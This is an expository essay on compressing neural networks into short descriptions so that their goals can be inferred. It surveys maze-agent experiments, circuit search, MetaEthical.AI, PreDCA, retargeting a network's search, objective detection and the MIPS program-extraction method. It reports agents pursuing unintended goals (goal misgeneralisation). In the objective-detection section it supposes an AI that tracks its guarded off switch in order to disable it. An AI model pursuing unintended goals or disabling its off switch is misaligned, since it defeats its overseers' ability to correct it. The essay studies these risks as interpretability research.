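# Compressing neural networks into high-level descriptions in order to infer their goals

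## Why a network might be summarised before its goals are inferred

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, whereas a person writes the rules in ordinary software. Large networks have billions of them, and no known method can determine directly from such a list what outcomes the network steers towards. One proposed approach is to first produce a much shorter description of what the network computes, then infer the network's goal from that description. Few researchers have proposed the two steps together, and most of the tools that might carry them out come from research on other problems.

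### Parameters, activations and goals

Training sets a network's parameters, or weights. The network processes an input layer by layer, multiplying and adding using these weights, and the intermediate results are called activations. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines, for example, a network that moves a cartoon mouse through mazes. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which pass the same small set of weights across every part of an image. About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16. The network takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. The rule that maps what a system observes to what it does is called its policy.

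Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that after training anyone can inspect every one of its millions of weights. The code and weights describe the network completely, but nobody who has them can explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

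Here, a goal is the outcome, or ranking of outcomes, that a system uses to select its actions. A utility function expresses such a ranking by giving higher numbers to outcomes the system prefers. A system with a goal usually also has a world model, which predicts what each action will cause, and a planner, which uses the goal and the predictions to choose an action. In a traditional hand-written chess program, these three parts are separate pieces of code, and a programmer can change the program's goal by editing one of them. A trained network may not be divided this way, and if it is, nothing marks the boundaries. Goal extraction means inferring a system's goal from its internals, its behaviour or both.

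People can disagree about how precisely to specify a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Each extra condition makes a different goal, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well some formal model of an agent fits the system. They may well be right about such fine distinctions, but we can still ask coarser questions, such as whether the mouse is heading for the cheese at all.

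### What behaviour leaves open

That coarser question has a well-known experiment behind it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered a maze game so that the cheese always lay in the upper right corner, and trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Then they put the cheese in random places. The agent still found its way through the mazes competently, but it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. (The idea for such a test came from Evan Hubinger, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).)

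Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, a term that Rohin Shah proposed. The agent's abilities carry over to new situations, but the intended goal does not. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compared two explanations of an agent's path in a small grid world: that the agent was seeking some reward, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal behind it. The goal-seeking explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for an agent that walked reliably to where the target used to be, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck once its starting point moved. The first agent was therefore competently pursuing a goal that nobody had intended.

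Watching the agent during training could not have told the two goals apart, because the cheese and the corner were in the same place. The same ambiguity arises in every attempt to infer a goal from behaviour. Moving the cheese exposed the difference, so behavioural tests work when the tester has guessed which two things to separate. That guess is easy in a maze with one piece of cheese. It was less obvious in a variant where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape, although the reward had never distinguished the two.

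Looking inside a network does not immediately reveal its goal either. In a third game, CoinRun, the agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level and largely ignore the coin it was supposed to collect. The agent has an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. To find out whether the actor was heading for the end wall or simply going right, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through, which suggests that the actor was simply going right. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would therefore have given the wrong answer, even though the designers had fixed the critic's purpose in advance.

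The description "it goes to the corner" is also too simple for some of these agents. Mini and colleagues examined a network from the same research that was trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

### Searching the raw network

If one part of a network holds its goal, the most direct way to find that part is to check them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons together with the connections among them. Each neuron is either in the subset or out of it, so a network with N neurons has 2^N subsets. The table assumes a computer that checks a million subsets a second.

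| Components (N) | Subsets (2^N) | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | about 10^12 | 13 days |
| 60 | about 10^18 | 37,000 years |
| 32,768 (one layer's activations in the maze network) | about 10^9,864 | no meaningful figure |

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. Forty names have about 10^48 possible orderings, yet a computer can alphabetise them instantly because sorting has a shortcut. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the circuit search have no comparable shortcut that works on every network, assuming a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept. Their proofs concern the worst case, and some more modest searches are feasible, but trying every candidate is infeasible for any network of practical interest.

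A complete search is possible on a tiny network, but it may return thousands of contradictory explanations of how the network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every circuit in the network and found 85 that perfectly reproduce its behaviour on their own. On average, each of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as 536 different combinations of logic gates.

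Rajcic and Søgaard tried to avoid the search by training classifiers to recognise goals from weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, but the classifiers did no better than chance at telling from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that goals are not directly encoded in weights, since many different weights can perform the same task. The evidence for that is thin. They acknowledge that the choice of classifier may be to blame, and the tasks consisted of sorting random points into two groups, which is a goal only in a loose sense. Still, if goals were easy to read from raw weights, one would expect the classifiers to succeed in a setting this simple.

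### The two steps

Summarising a network first reduces the number of subsets to check. If an analyst could replace 40 components with 20 that do the same work, the number of subsets would fall from a trillion to a million, and checking them would take one second instead of 13 days. In general, halving the number of components reduces the number of subsets to its square root.

The other gain is that the parts of a summary can have meanings. A summary here is a description, much shorter than a network's list of parameters, that is meant to describe what the network computes. For the maze agent it might be "locate the top right corner, find an open path to it, and take the next step along that path". A rival summary might replace "the top right corner" with "the cheese". Both fit the agent's behaviour in every training maze. They differ only in the goal, which a reader can see without searching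 for it. Some proposed methods are meant to produce summaries of this form, with the goal, the world model and the planner written out separately.

Rule extraction, the attempt to turn trained networks into if-then rules, is an older precedent for this approach. The survey *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) describes algorithms that searched subsets of the weights leading into a unit, smallest first, for those sufficient to activate it. Researchers had to cap the number of conditions in a rule to keep the search manageable. Others made the network simpler and sparser first, which made the rules easier to extract. These researchers weren't trying to infer goals, but they too simplified the network before interpreting it. Adolfi and colleagues also come close to the two-step idea when they ask for short descriptions that an analyst can query efficiently.

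Summarising the network first helps only if producing the summary is easier than the search it is meant to replace. It must also be possible to read a goal from the summary. A list of the turns the mouse takes in each maze could be accurate, and even fairly short, without mentioning a destination. The summary also has to be faithful, meaning that it is right about how the network works as well as about its usual outputs. "Go to the cheese" is very short and fits everything the mouse did in training, but it is wrong about how the network works.

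### Short descriptions and small networks

Engineers routinely shrink networks to make them faster and save memory. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little, quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. None of these methods produces a summary. For example, quantising the maze network's 3.5 million parameters from 32 bits each to 4 bits reduces their total size from 112 million bits to 14 million, but the result is still a list of 3.5 million unlabelled numbers.

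Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand the compressed versions. Distillation has a further drawback. The smaller network learns from the original's outputs and may compute them differently, so what an analyst finds inside it may not hold for the original. Pruning is a little more useful. Méloux and colleagues cite pruning studies to support an assumption behind most attempts to summarise networks, that a small part of the network produces most of its behaviour, but identifying that part does not show what it computes.

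The usual measure of shortness is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. Tic-tac-toe, for example, can unfold in 255,168 ways, and a table with a safe reply for every position would be long. Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough for unbeatable play. A short program can print the whole table by applying those rules to each position, so the program is a much shorter description of the table.

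The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For the table, it is at most the length of the program just described. A shorter program might exist, and no general method can rule that out. Such a method would have to run every shorter program to see what it produces, but some of them never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. A short description therefore sets an upper limit on the complexity, but it is usually impossible to find out how far below that limit the true value lies.

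The shortest description of a network is not always the most useful one to an analyst. Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent using a program that generates mazes, a learning algorithm and some random starting numbers. If the run is exactly repeatable, these three things are enough to reproduce all the agent's parameters, and they are plausibly far shorter than the parameters themselves. But the only goal they specify is the cheese. The corner appears only as the cheese's location, so an analyst would have to run the training and watch the agent to discover that it goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. A summary therefore has to describe what the trained network computes, which is a stronger requirement than being short and exact.

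Lillicrap and Kording doubt that highly capable networks have short high-level descriptions. They argue that playing Go well takes so many rules that nobody knows the number, and that the rules left out of any short list would still matter a good deal. A system with broad abilities would be even harder to summarise, because much of what it knows is plain fact about a complicated world. Their example is that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns, which no clever rule would generate.

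If Lillicrap and Kording are right, a short summary of everything in such a network is impossible, but a summary for inferring goals could perhaps leave out the balloons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, distinguishes aims that require understanding only certain components from aims that may require understanding the entire model. Confirming that the maze agent tracks the corner looks like the first kind. Establishing that a network has no further goal that its usual inputs never bring out looks much more like the second, and Lillicrap and Kording's doubt applies most strongly to aims of that kind.

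## Proposals for describing a network as a decision-maker

A summary that leaves out most of what a network knows must still include whatever selects the network's actions. One natural way to do this is to describe the network as a decision-maker with a world model, a goal and a planner. Since 2019, several people have proposed ways to produce such a description, mostly in posts on online forums for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The posts are mostly definitions and arguments, with few experiments.

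Two of the four main proposals, June Ku's MetaEthical.AI and Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, are designed to let an AI work out what people want and pursue it. The other two, John Wentworth's "retarget the search" and Paul Colognese and Arun Jose's objective-detection agenda, deal with a network's own goals. Ku's and Kosoy's proposals are still useful for inferring a network's goals because both had to define what it takes for a physical system to have a goal, and neither definition requires the system to be a brain.

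| Proposal | What goes in | What the method computes | What comes out | Whose goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaEthical.AI | A complete causal model of the world and the brains in it | The decision algorithm that best matches each brain | A utility function for each person, then one for everybody | People's |
| PreDCA and its 2022 adaptation | An AI's beliefs about the world | A score for each utility function a person might have | Probabilities for the person's utility function | A person's |
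| Retarget the search | A trained network | Where its search process is, and where the target goes | The same network with a new target | The network's |
| Objective detection | A trained network and its activations | Which parts have the properties of an objective | An estimate of what the network is aiming at | The network's |

### Matching physical states to decisions

In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. A causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, records how each part of a system depends on the others, so it can be used to predict the effects of changing a part. Ku has to assume such a model of the brain because nobody has one, but a neural network's code and weights already provide a causal model of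 the network.

Ku wants to derive a decision algorithm from this model, describing the same brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) lists the conditions the algorithm must meet. It requires a map from brain states to decision states, which Ku calls an implementation function. With this map, there are two ways to get from a brain state to a decision. One is to let the brain run and then translate the result into a decision. The other is to translate the brain state into a decision state first and then run the decision algorithm. The map is acceptable only if both routes always lead to the same decision.

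Suppose, for example, that a thermostat stores the room's temperature as three binary digits. Its eight internal states stand for 16 to 23 degrees, and its circuit turns the heating on in the lower four and off in the upper four. A candidate decision algorithm has only two states, "too cold" and "warm enough", and turns the heating on when the state is "too cold". The map from the circuit's states to the algorithm's sends 16 to 19 degrees to "too cold" and 20 to 23 to "warm enough".

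At 18 degrees, the circuit turns the heating on. If we translate first, 18 becomes "too cold", and the algorithm also decides to heat. The two routes agree here and from the other seven states. If the map had put 19 degrees under "warm enough", they would disagree there, because the circuit would heat the room and the algorithm would not. Of the 2^8 = 256 ways to assign eight states to these two labels, only one passes the test. The test resembles causal abstraction, a match between a network and a simpler model in which interventions on one have the same effects as on the other.

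Agreement between the routes isn't enough to pick out a useful description, because an eight-state algorithm that copies the circuit state by state also makes the routes agree, and it explains nothing. Ku therefore wants the algorithm to compress the brain's transition function, the rule that takes each brain state to the next, so two states are better than eight. But a very short algorithm might cover only a single reflex, so Ku also wants it to be "ambitious" and to explain as much of the brain as it can.

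These conditions also fail to rule out a description in which the thermostat wants a cold room but always picks the worst action for getting one. This description has two states, passes the test of the two routes, and is about as short as the sensible one. Ku rules it out by requiring the algorithm to be coherent and rational, so that its beliefs obey the laws of probability and its choices serve its preferences. That is an assumption about the system, and no amount of data about the circuit would establish it. The assumption is harmless for a thermostat, but it could lead us to infer the wrong goal for a system that really is bad at getting what it wants.

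Ku's conditions combine David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Ku has also written the definitions as a program in setlX, a programming language based on set theory, which makes the proposal far more precise than most philosophical accounts of belief and desire. At one point, about 42% of the program's procedures had automated tests.

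Nobody can run the program on a real brain or a large network. Ku expects the computation to grow doubly exponentially, and the thermostat example shows why. A system of 20 on-off units has 2^20 states, about a million, so there are about 2^1,000,000 ways to map them to two decision states. Ku also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which a working version would have to approximate.

After finding a person's decision algorithm, Ku's procedure looks for the values the person would reach by better satisfying their preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to care less about status. The program would simulate every way the person's brain might continue, and give more weight to continuations that are likely, that make better decisions by the person's own standards, and that still count as the same person. It would then combine everybody's resulting utility functions into one. An analyst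 who wants to know what a network is pursuing now should stop before this stage, because it outputs what the network would value after reflection.

A commenter on Ku's talk raised a problem that also matters at the earlier stage. In a simple thermostat, a metal spring bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. The same spring could be part of a device that is trying to warm the room or one that is trying to cool it, depending on whether the switch runs a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that the simplest systems have goals only about their own sensory states. On this view, a system's goals concern the outside world only if it reasons about what causes what it senses.

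Even a good account of a thermostat's goal may not tell the owner of the house whether the room will get hotter. Networks have the same problem. The maze network outputs a set of numbers, and one of them means "up" only because the game treats it that way. So a summary meant for inferring goals probably has to describe what the outputs do, even though no part of the network contains that information.

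The same commenter also asked for whom a description in terms of beliefs and desires is the better explanation. A being that knew all the physics of a brain could predict every movement without mentioning desires. Compression partly answers this, because a two-state description of the thermostat is shorter than an eight-state one even for a reader who could use either. How much shorter depends on the language chosen for the descriptions.

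### Scoring possible goals

Kosoy's PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", centres on a formula rather than a list of conditions like Ku's. An AI that followed PreDCA would look for the agents that helped create it, pick out its user among them, infer the user's utility function and then act on that function.

In 2022, three researchers working under Wentworth published a simpler and, by their own account, much less rigorous version. They considered an AI like EfficientZero, which learns to play games by predicting where its moves will lead and searching through the predictions. A more capable AI of this kind would have a world model that includes a model of its operator. They wanted to extract the operator's utility function from the world model and make it the target of the AI's search.

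They judge a candidate utility function U by how competent it makes the operator look. Take a large collection of random policies, and ask what fraction of them would do at least as well as the operator's own policy, on average over the possible worlds, if U were the measure of success. The smaller the fraction, the more it looks as though the operator is pursuing U. The score g turns this into bits:

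g = −log₂ (the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the operator, judged by U)

A complicated utility function can make almost any behaviour look competent, so the researchers penalise complexity. K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, and the probability of U is proportional to

2^g × 2^−K(U)

Suppose, for example, that the operator plays chess and occasionally blunders. One candidate, U2, is simply "win". Judged by U2, one random policy in 16 does as well as the operator, so g is 4, and U2 takes 3 bits to write down. Another candidate, U1, is "win, except on the following occasions", with a list of exceptions that matches the blunders. By that standard the operator hardly makes a mistake. Only one random policy in 1,024 does as well, so g is 10, but the exceptions bring the complexity to 12 bits. (The numbers are much too small for real chess.)

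| Candidate | g | K(U) | Score, 2^(g−K) | Score if g counts double, 2^(2g−K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1, "win, except on these occasions" | 10 | 12 | 1/4 | 256 |
| U2, "win" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 32 |

U2 is favored by eight to one, because the exceptions in U1 improve the fit by 6 bits but add 9 bits of complexity. The researchers hope to deal with human irrationality in this way, by counting a blunder as a lapse in competence and not as part of the goal. But weighting a bit of fit equally with a bit of complexity is a choice. They expect the best weighting to be different, and suggest finding it by trial on simple test agents. Counting g double, as in the last column, favors U1 by eight to one instead.

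The choice of random policies matters just as much. A commenter on PreDCA pointed to a utility function that gives 1 to anybody who acts exactly as the operator does and 0 to everybody else. Suppose the random policies are sequences of coin flips. Each further two-way choice by the operator halves the chance that a random policy matches the whole sequence, so g rises by one bit. K stays the same once the utility function contains a program that reproduces the operator's behaviour. If that program is 300 bits long and the operator makes 1,000 choices, the score is 2^700, and the formula gives behaving exactly like the operator as the operator's goal.

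Making simple policies more common in the collection fixes this. A policy that a 300-bit program can produce then has a probability of roughly 2^−300, so g cannot go much above 300. The score for this empty goal falls to about 1, and a simple goal that the operator pursues well can now beat it.

Preferring simple goals can also lead to the wrong one. Another commenter gave the example of a person who might want either happiness as measured by certain brain chemicals or a richer kind of happiness that keeping brains in vats would not satisfy. An ordinary life serves both goals about equally well, so g is about the same for each, and the formula favours the chemical measure because it is easier to specify.

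The description so far assumes that the operator's policy is known. In practice, the policy would be somewhere inside the world model, and the researchers admit they cannot find it. They would have to list all the computations in the world model, measure g for each, and swap each one for random alternatives to see how the alternatives perform. They do not know how to list the computations in a neural network even in principle. One of them suggested searching through subnetworks, or through pairs of regions in activation space, but added that neither is a practical space to search. The toy version they built had tiny lists of utility functions, policies and environments, and an agent clearly separated from its surroundings.

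Kosoy has proposed a theoretical solution as part of a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Its main tool, the bridge transform, takes an AI's beliefs about the world and returns the programs running in that world. Roughly, a program counts as running if the AI's beliefs would rule out the program having produced any other output. Nobody has turned this into a method that works on a neural network.

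Even a complete list would include many agents besides the operator. Chess programs would score highly because their goals are very simple and they pursue them much better than people pursue theirs. Evolution might also score highly. A classifier would then have to identify the operator, which Kosoy's version makes easier by considering only agents who helped to create the AI.

Much of this difficulty goes away if we want to infer a network's own goal, because the network is the policy and anyone with the weights can run it in as many situations as their compute allows. To score the maze agent, we would compare it with random policies over a collection of mazes, first by how often it reaches the cheese and then by how often it reaches the corner. If the cheese is in the corner in every maze, g is the same for both goals. If the cheese can be anywhere, the corner gets the higher score.

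So the result depends on which mazes go into the collection, and the three researchers were unsure how to choose the corresponding collection of worlds for their AI. Using the AI's current beliefs can mean testing every alternative policy from a moment when the agent is about to die. Using simple worlds favours agents that do well in very unrealistic worlds. A more basic limit is that the score depends only on what a policy does, so two networks that behave alike get the same g even if they work differently inside. The score can therefore rank the goals a summary might contain, but it cannot establish that the summary is faithful.

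### Finding the search and its target

Wentworth's proposal requires examining a network's internals. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* begins with a complaint that people who design elaborate schemes for aligning AI often add that everything would go better with great interpretability tools, meaning tools for understanding those internals. Wentworth argues that with tools that good, one could skip the scheme. An engineer would find the network's internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, find the process the network uses to search for plans, and make that concept the search's new target.

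This requires two assumptions. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that the structure of the world leads different minds, including artificial ones, to tend to arrive at the same concepts. If it is false, the network may have no internal concept that corresponds to what people want. The second is that training has produced a general-purpose search process that can take different targets, much as a satnav can take different destinations.

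Wentworth wants to replace the search's target, but anyone who has found where the target is stored can read it before overwriting it. The summary needed for this would be very short, since it would have to identify the search and its target but could leave out nearly everything else the network knows. One commenter thought that being able to read the target would be very valuable even if nobody could change it directly, because developers could check it during training and start again with a modified procedure if it was wrong.

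Wentworth acknowledges several remaining problems in the post. Engineers would probably have to express the target by combining the network's own concepts, as a sentence combines words, rather than by finding a single matching concept, and some targets may be hard to express this way. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier than "human values". Engineers might also have to repeat the operation throughout training, including while the search was only partly formed. He would not want to try it on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

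In the comments, Rohin Shah doubted that the search process exists. He considers its existence a very specific claim about how intelligence works, given how little is known about the subject. He also thinks such a search would be inefficient. A network that can perform 10^15 operations cannot examine 10^100 plans. It might examine 10^6 and take the best, but something else would first have to narrow the 10^100 possibilities to those 10^6, and most of the selection would happen in that earlier step. Retargeting the final comparison would not change it.

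Wentworth replied that a search does not have to try everything. A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, estimates how far each partial path still has to go and extends the most promising one. Shah answered that such estimates are usually specific to the goal, so an engineer who changed the goal would have to replace them too. Wentworth responded that a program can generate the estimates automatically by relaxing the problem's constraints. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance, which gives a usable estimate for any destination. A maze-solver built this way could switch its goal from the corner to the cheese without learning anything new.

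They turned out to be picturing different systems. Shah had in mind a network that is one big search with a single fixed goal, and he saw no reason why training would not fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. Wentworth was picturing a network that calls a search routine repeatedly, with a new subproblem each time, and he wanted to change only the outermost call. Shah accepted that a trained network could be built like that, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to what they were trained on, with search in a smaller role.

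They also disagreed about whether a human could be retargeted in this way. Shah doubted it, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, and gave the example of a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. He argued that evolution prepared nobody for either task, so people must have some general ability to plan for whatever goal they are given. He conceded that most people rarely use this ability and mostly act out of habit, so a retargeted person would be quite unlike a normal one.

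Another commenter gave the chess engine Stockfish as an example of a system that relies on goal-specific shortcuts. Stockfish does search, but it also depends on finely tuned rules for judging who is winning and on tables of solved endgames. If its goal were instead about how many pawns it has, those rules would be useless and the tables would need recomputing. Wentworth agreed about specialised systems, but argued that most of the danger comes from general ones.

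An analyst who understood Stockfish's shortcuts could tell that it was trying to win, because the shortcuts contain a lot of information about winning. But an analyst who changed the target and then read it back would get a false picture of how the engine would play, because the old shortcuts would still influence its moves. A target is a good summary of a system's goal only to the extent that the rest of the system would work equally well for any other target.

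Some trained agents may have no target to find. The CoinRun agent, which seems to simply go right, may be an example. Wentworth conjectures that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous anyway.

Another reason Shah preferred other schemes is that they can use imperfect tools. In debate, for instance, two AIs argue in front of a judge, and one could point out that its opponent's activations suggest thoughts about making pathogens. That would be useful even if nobody understood the rest of the opponent. Retargeting, by contrast, needs all three of the search, the concept and the connection between them.

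### Reading only the world model

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, by Thane Ruthenis, argues that researchers can get most of the benefit without understanding the search. Suppose they could read and edit everything in an AI's world model but could not interpret its plans, habits or goals. They could discard the rest of the AI and train a new policy on the world model, aimed from the start at a concept they had found there. Or they might write a search procedure by hand, which Ruthenis expects to be fairly simple once the world model is available.

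The argument for feasibility is that many parts of a mind need to consult the world model, so its contents should be in a consistent format that all of them can use. If so, researchers who worked out the format could read the whole model at once, instead of deciphering one concept at a time. Habits and goals need only consistent inputs and outputs. Training can leave their internals messy, and Ruthenis expects that people would have to decipher them individually.

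If that is right, the goal would be among the hardest parts of a network to read. The world model could still help by showing which concepts the goal might refer to. An analyst who knew how a network represents "corner" and "cheese" would still have to find out which one the network was heading for, but would at least know what to look for. The world model of a sufficiently reflective AI would also contain information about the AI itself, including what it cares about, which Ruthenis describes as a manual for the rest of its mind. He advises against counting on this, because an AI that advanced is probably not safe to examine.

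Ruthenis acknowledges that there is mixed evidence that networks have a single, consistently formatted world model. A technique called ROME edits individual facts in language models. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model's text about the tower places it in Rome, but its text about Rome does not mention the tower. A model that stored all its information about Rome in one place should not behave like this. Similarly, editing a fact about cheese does not change the model's output about particular kinds of cheese.

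Ruthenis thinks researchers haven't found a unified world model partly because their search has fallen short and partly because the model does not fully exist yet, since only more capable systems need one. He argues that a system can use separate models for separate tasks. For example, an AI that plays chess and debates people can keep its models of the two tasks apart until it has to do both with the same person. An angry argument may then affect how the person plays, so the AI needs to connect what it knows about chess and debate. This is a reason to expect more unified models as systems take on broader work, but it doesn't help anyone summarise a network that lacks one.

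### Looking for the properties of an objective

Colognese and Jose start from the goal instead, defining an objective as the criterion that an agent's internal machinery uses to select actions leading to its target outcome. In a chess engine, this would be the function that evaluates positions, and in a thermostat, the stored number for the ideal temperature. The target outcome is in the world, but the objective is inside the agent, so anyone who could find and interpret the objective would know what the agent was aiming at.

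This definition differs from Wentworth's proposal in that a thermostat has an objective even though it does not search for anything. Colognese and Jose allow the machinery to be an explicit search, a set of rules of thumb, or a mixture of the two, but they expect objectives to be easier to find in agents that search, because the criterion should have more structure in those agents.

Jose had earlier tried to find an objective without first defining what an objective is. In *Trying to isolate objectives*, he describes training an agent on one reward until it knew its environment well, then training it on a different reward in the same environment. Because the agent already understood the environment, the changes in its weights during the second round should mostly have reflected changes in its objective.

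To test this, he subtracted those changes from the original agent. If they represented "pursue the new reward", subtracting them should have produced an agent that avoided it. He briefly retrained the altered agent on the original reward to repair any general damage, then looked for signs of avoidance and found none. Jose concluded that the second round had altered much besides the objective, including the agent's habits of action, and that he had been wrong to assume that reversing a change in the weights reverses its effect on the goal. He did not try training many copies on many rewards and averaging the changes, which might have cancelled out the irrelevant ones.

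He also came to doubt that every agent has an objective to isolate. An agent might have only a pointer to something in its environment that specifies what to pursue, so researchers would have to follow the pointer to find the goal. Or it might have rules of thumb, each triggered by a different situation, that together look like the pursuit of a goal.

A commenter on that post came closest to proposing the two steps explicitly. The commenter argued that Jose should build an abstract model of the AI and use interpretability to connect it to the parameters, so that one could estimate the model from the weights and also translate a desired change in the model into a change in the weights. On this view, talking about "the AI's objectives" means using an abstract model that includes objectives. The commenter thought other abstract models might be useful too, and that including the AI's environment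 in the model was legitimate and even necessary. Jose agreed, and said he had mistakenly thought his abstract model was already good enough.

The commenter warned, however, that such a model could mislead. Someone who studied humans only in the environment where they evolved might have concluded that they want nutritious food, and would not have predicted that they would invent Doritos. Even a correct reading of part of the brain can be misleading. Monitoring the neurons involved in thinking about bananas might reveal that a person plans to get one, but the banana is a step towards another goal, and if somebody rewired those neurons, the person might find another way to achieve that goal.

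The later agenda with Colognese attempts to define an objective before searching a network for one. They call this approach top-down, in contrast to research that starts from small components and works up. They plan to list properties that every objective must have, which researchers could use to rule out parts of a network that lack them, and properties that only objectives have, which researchers could use to identify one.

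Colognese and Jose have a few candidates for the first list. An objective must carry information about the target outcome, because otherwise it could not distinguish actions that lead to it from actions that do not. In a complicated environment, it will usually need up-to-date information as well. An AI that wanted to disable its off switch would have to track where the switch was and how people were guarding it, so that information should show up in whatever was selecting its actions. The machinery that selects actions must also use the objective, which excludes anything that only processes images, for example. Colognese and Jose then used probes, small models trained to read one fact from a network's activations, to look for information about the cheese in maze networks.

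They describe these properties as rather weak, and they have nothing yet for the second list. An agent heading for the cheese also needs to know where the walls are, and the location of the walls has the same properties: it is current, it affects whether the agent will reach its target, and the machinery that selects actions uses it. The properties therefore cannot distinguish the goal from the parts of the world model that the agent uses to pursue it. They also cannot distinguish an agent that seeks something from one that avoids it, because both have to keep track of where it is. To find out whether a mouse is chasing the cheese or running away from it, an analyst would have to know how the network uses the cheese's location.

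## Turning small networks into programs and state machines

To find out how the maze network uses the cheese's location, an analyst would need a description of the whole computation, from the picture of the maze to the choice of move. For some small networks, researchers can produce such a description automatically, as a program, a state machine or a decision tree. They developed these methods to verify networks, discover algorithms or study what networks learn, not to infer goals. Some methods examine a network's internals closely, while others use little more than its outputs.

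### From hidden states to Python code

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores its memory in a list of numbers called the hidden state. One function combines the old hidden state with the next item to produce a new hidden state, and another computes an output from the new state. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called MIPS that turns such networks into short Python programs.

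Suppose the task is to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can do this. There are about 75 million combinations of width, depth and hidden-state size, so it tries only some of them, in order of increasing size, and trains five networks for each until one gets every test example right. Then it works backwards to see if a smaller network can also do the task.

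The second step simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same thing. For example, doubling every number in the hidden state and halving the weights applied to it changes none of the outputs. MIPS picks a tidy set from among these equivalents and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this step, the program for a network that adds up the last five numbers it has read was correct but baffling, full of constants such as 483 and −187. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

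Next, MIPS records the hidden states while the network runs and looks for a code in them. In the addition network they form four tight clusters, as expected if the network stores two bits. Any cluster could stand for any pair of bits, so MIPS tries all 24 assignments and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. (The computation grows quickly, since four bits would mean 16 clusters and about 2 × 10^13 assignments.) Other networks store whole numbers, and their hidden states fall on evenly spaced points. If the values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5.

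After this decoding, the network's two functions are tables of bits or whole numbers, and in the last step MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce them. For addition, it found that the output is 1 when an odd number of three bits (the two digits and the carry) are 1, and that the new carry is 1 when at least two of them are. This is the method children learn at school, and MIPS recovered it from the network without any examples of human code.

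Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and counted a task as solved if the program was right every time. MIPS solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The researchers had already dropped any task that their recurrent networks could not learn, so the score measures only how often MIPS can convert a working network into a program. The networks were tiny. Sixteen of the tasks needed a hidden state of just one number, and the largest needed 81.

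Many of the failures were near misses. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the tables, so no exact formula fit. Other networks did not use a discrete code at all. For example, the networks that tracked the most frequent digit in a sequence stored a continuous quantity, which MIPS cannot represent.

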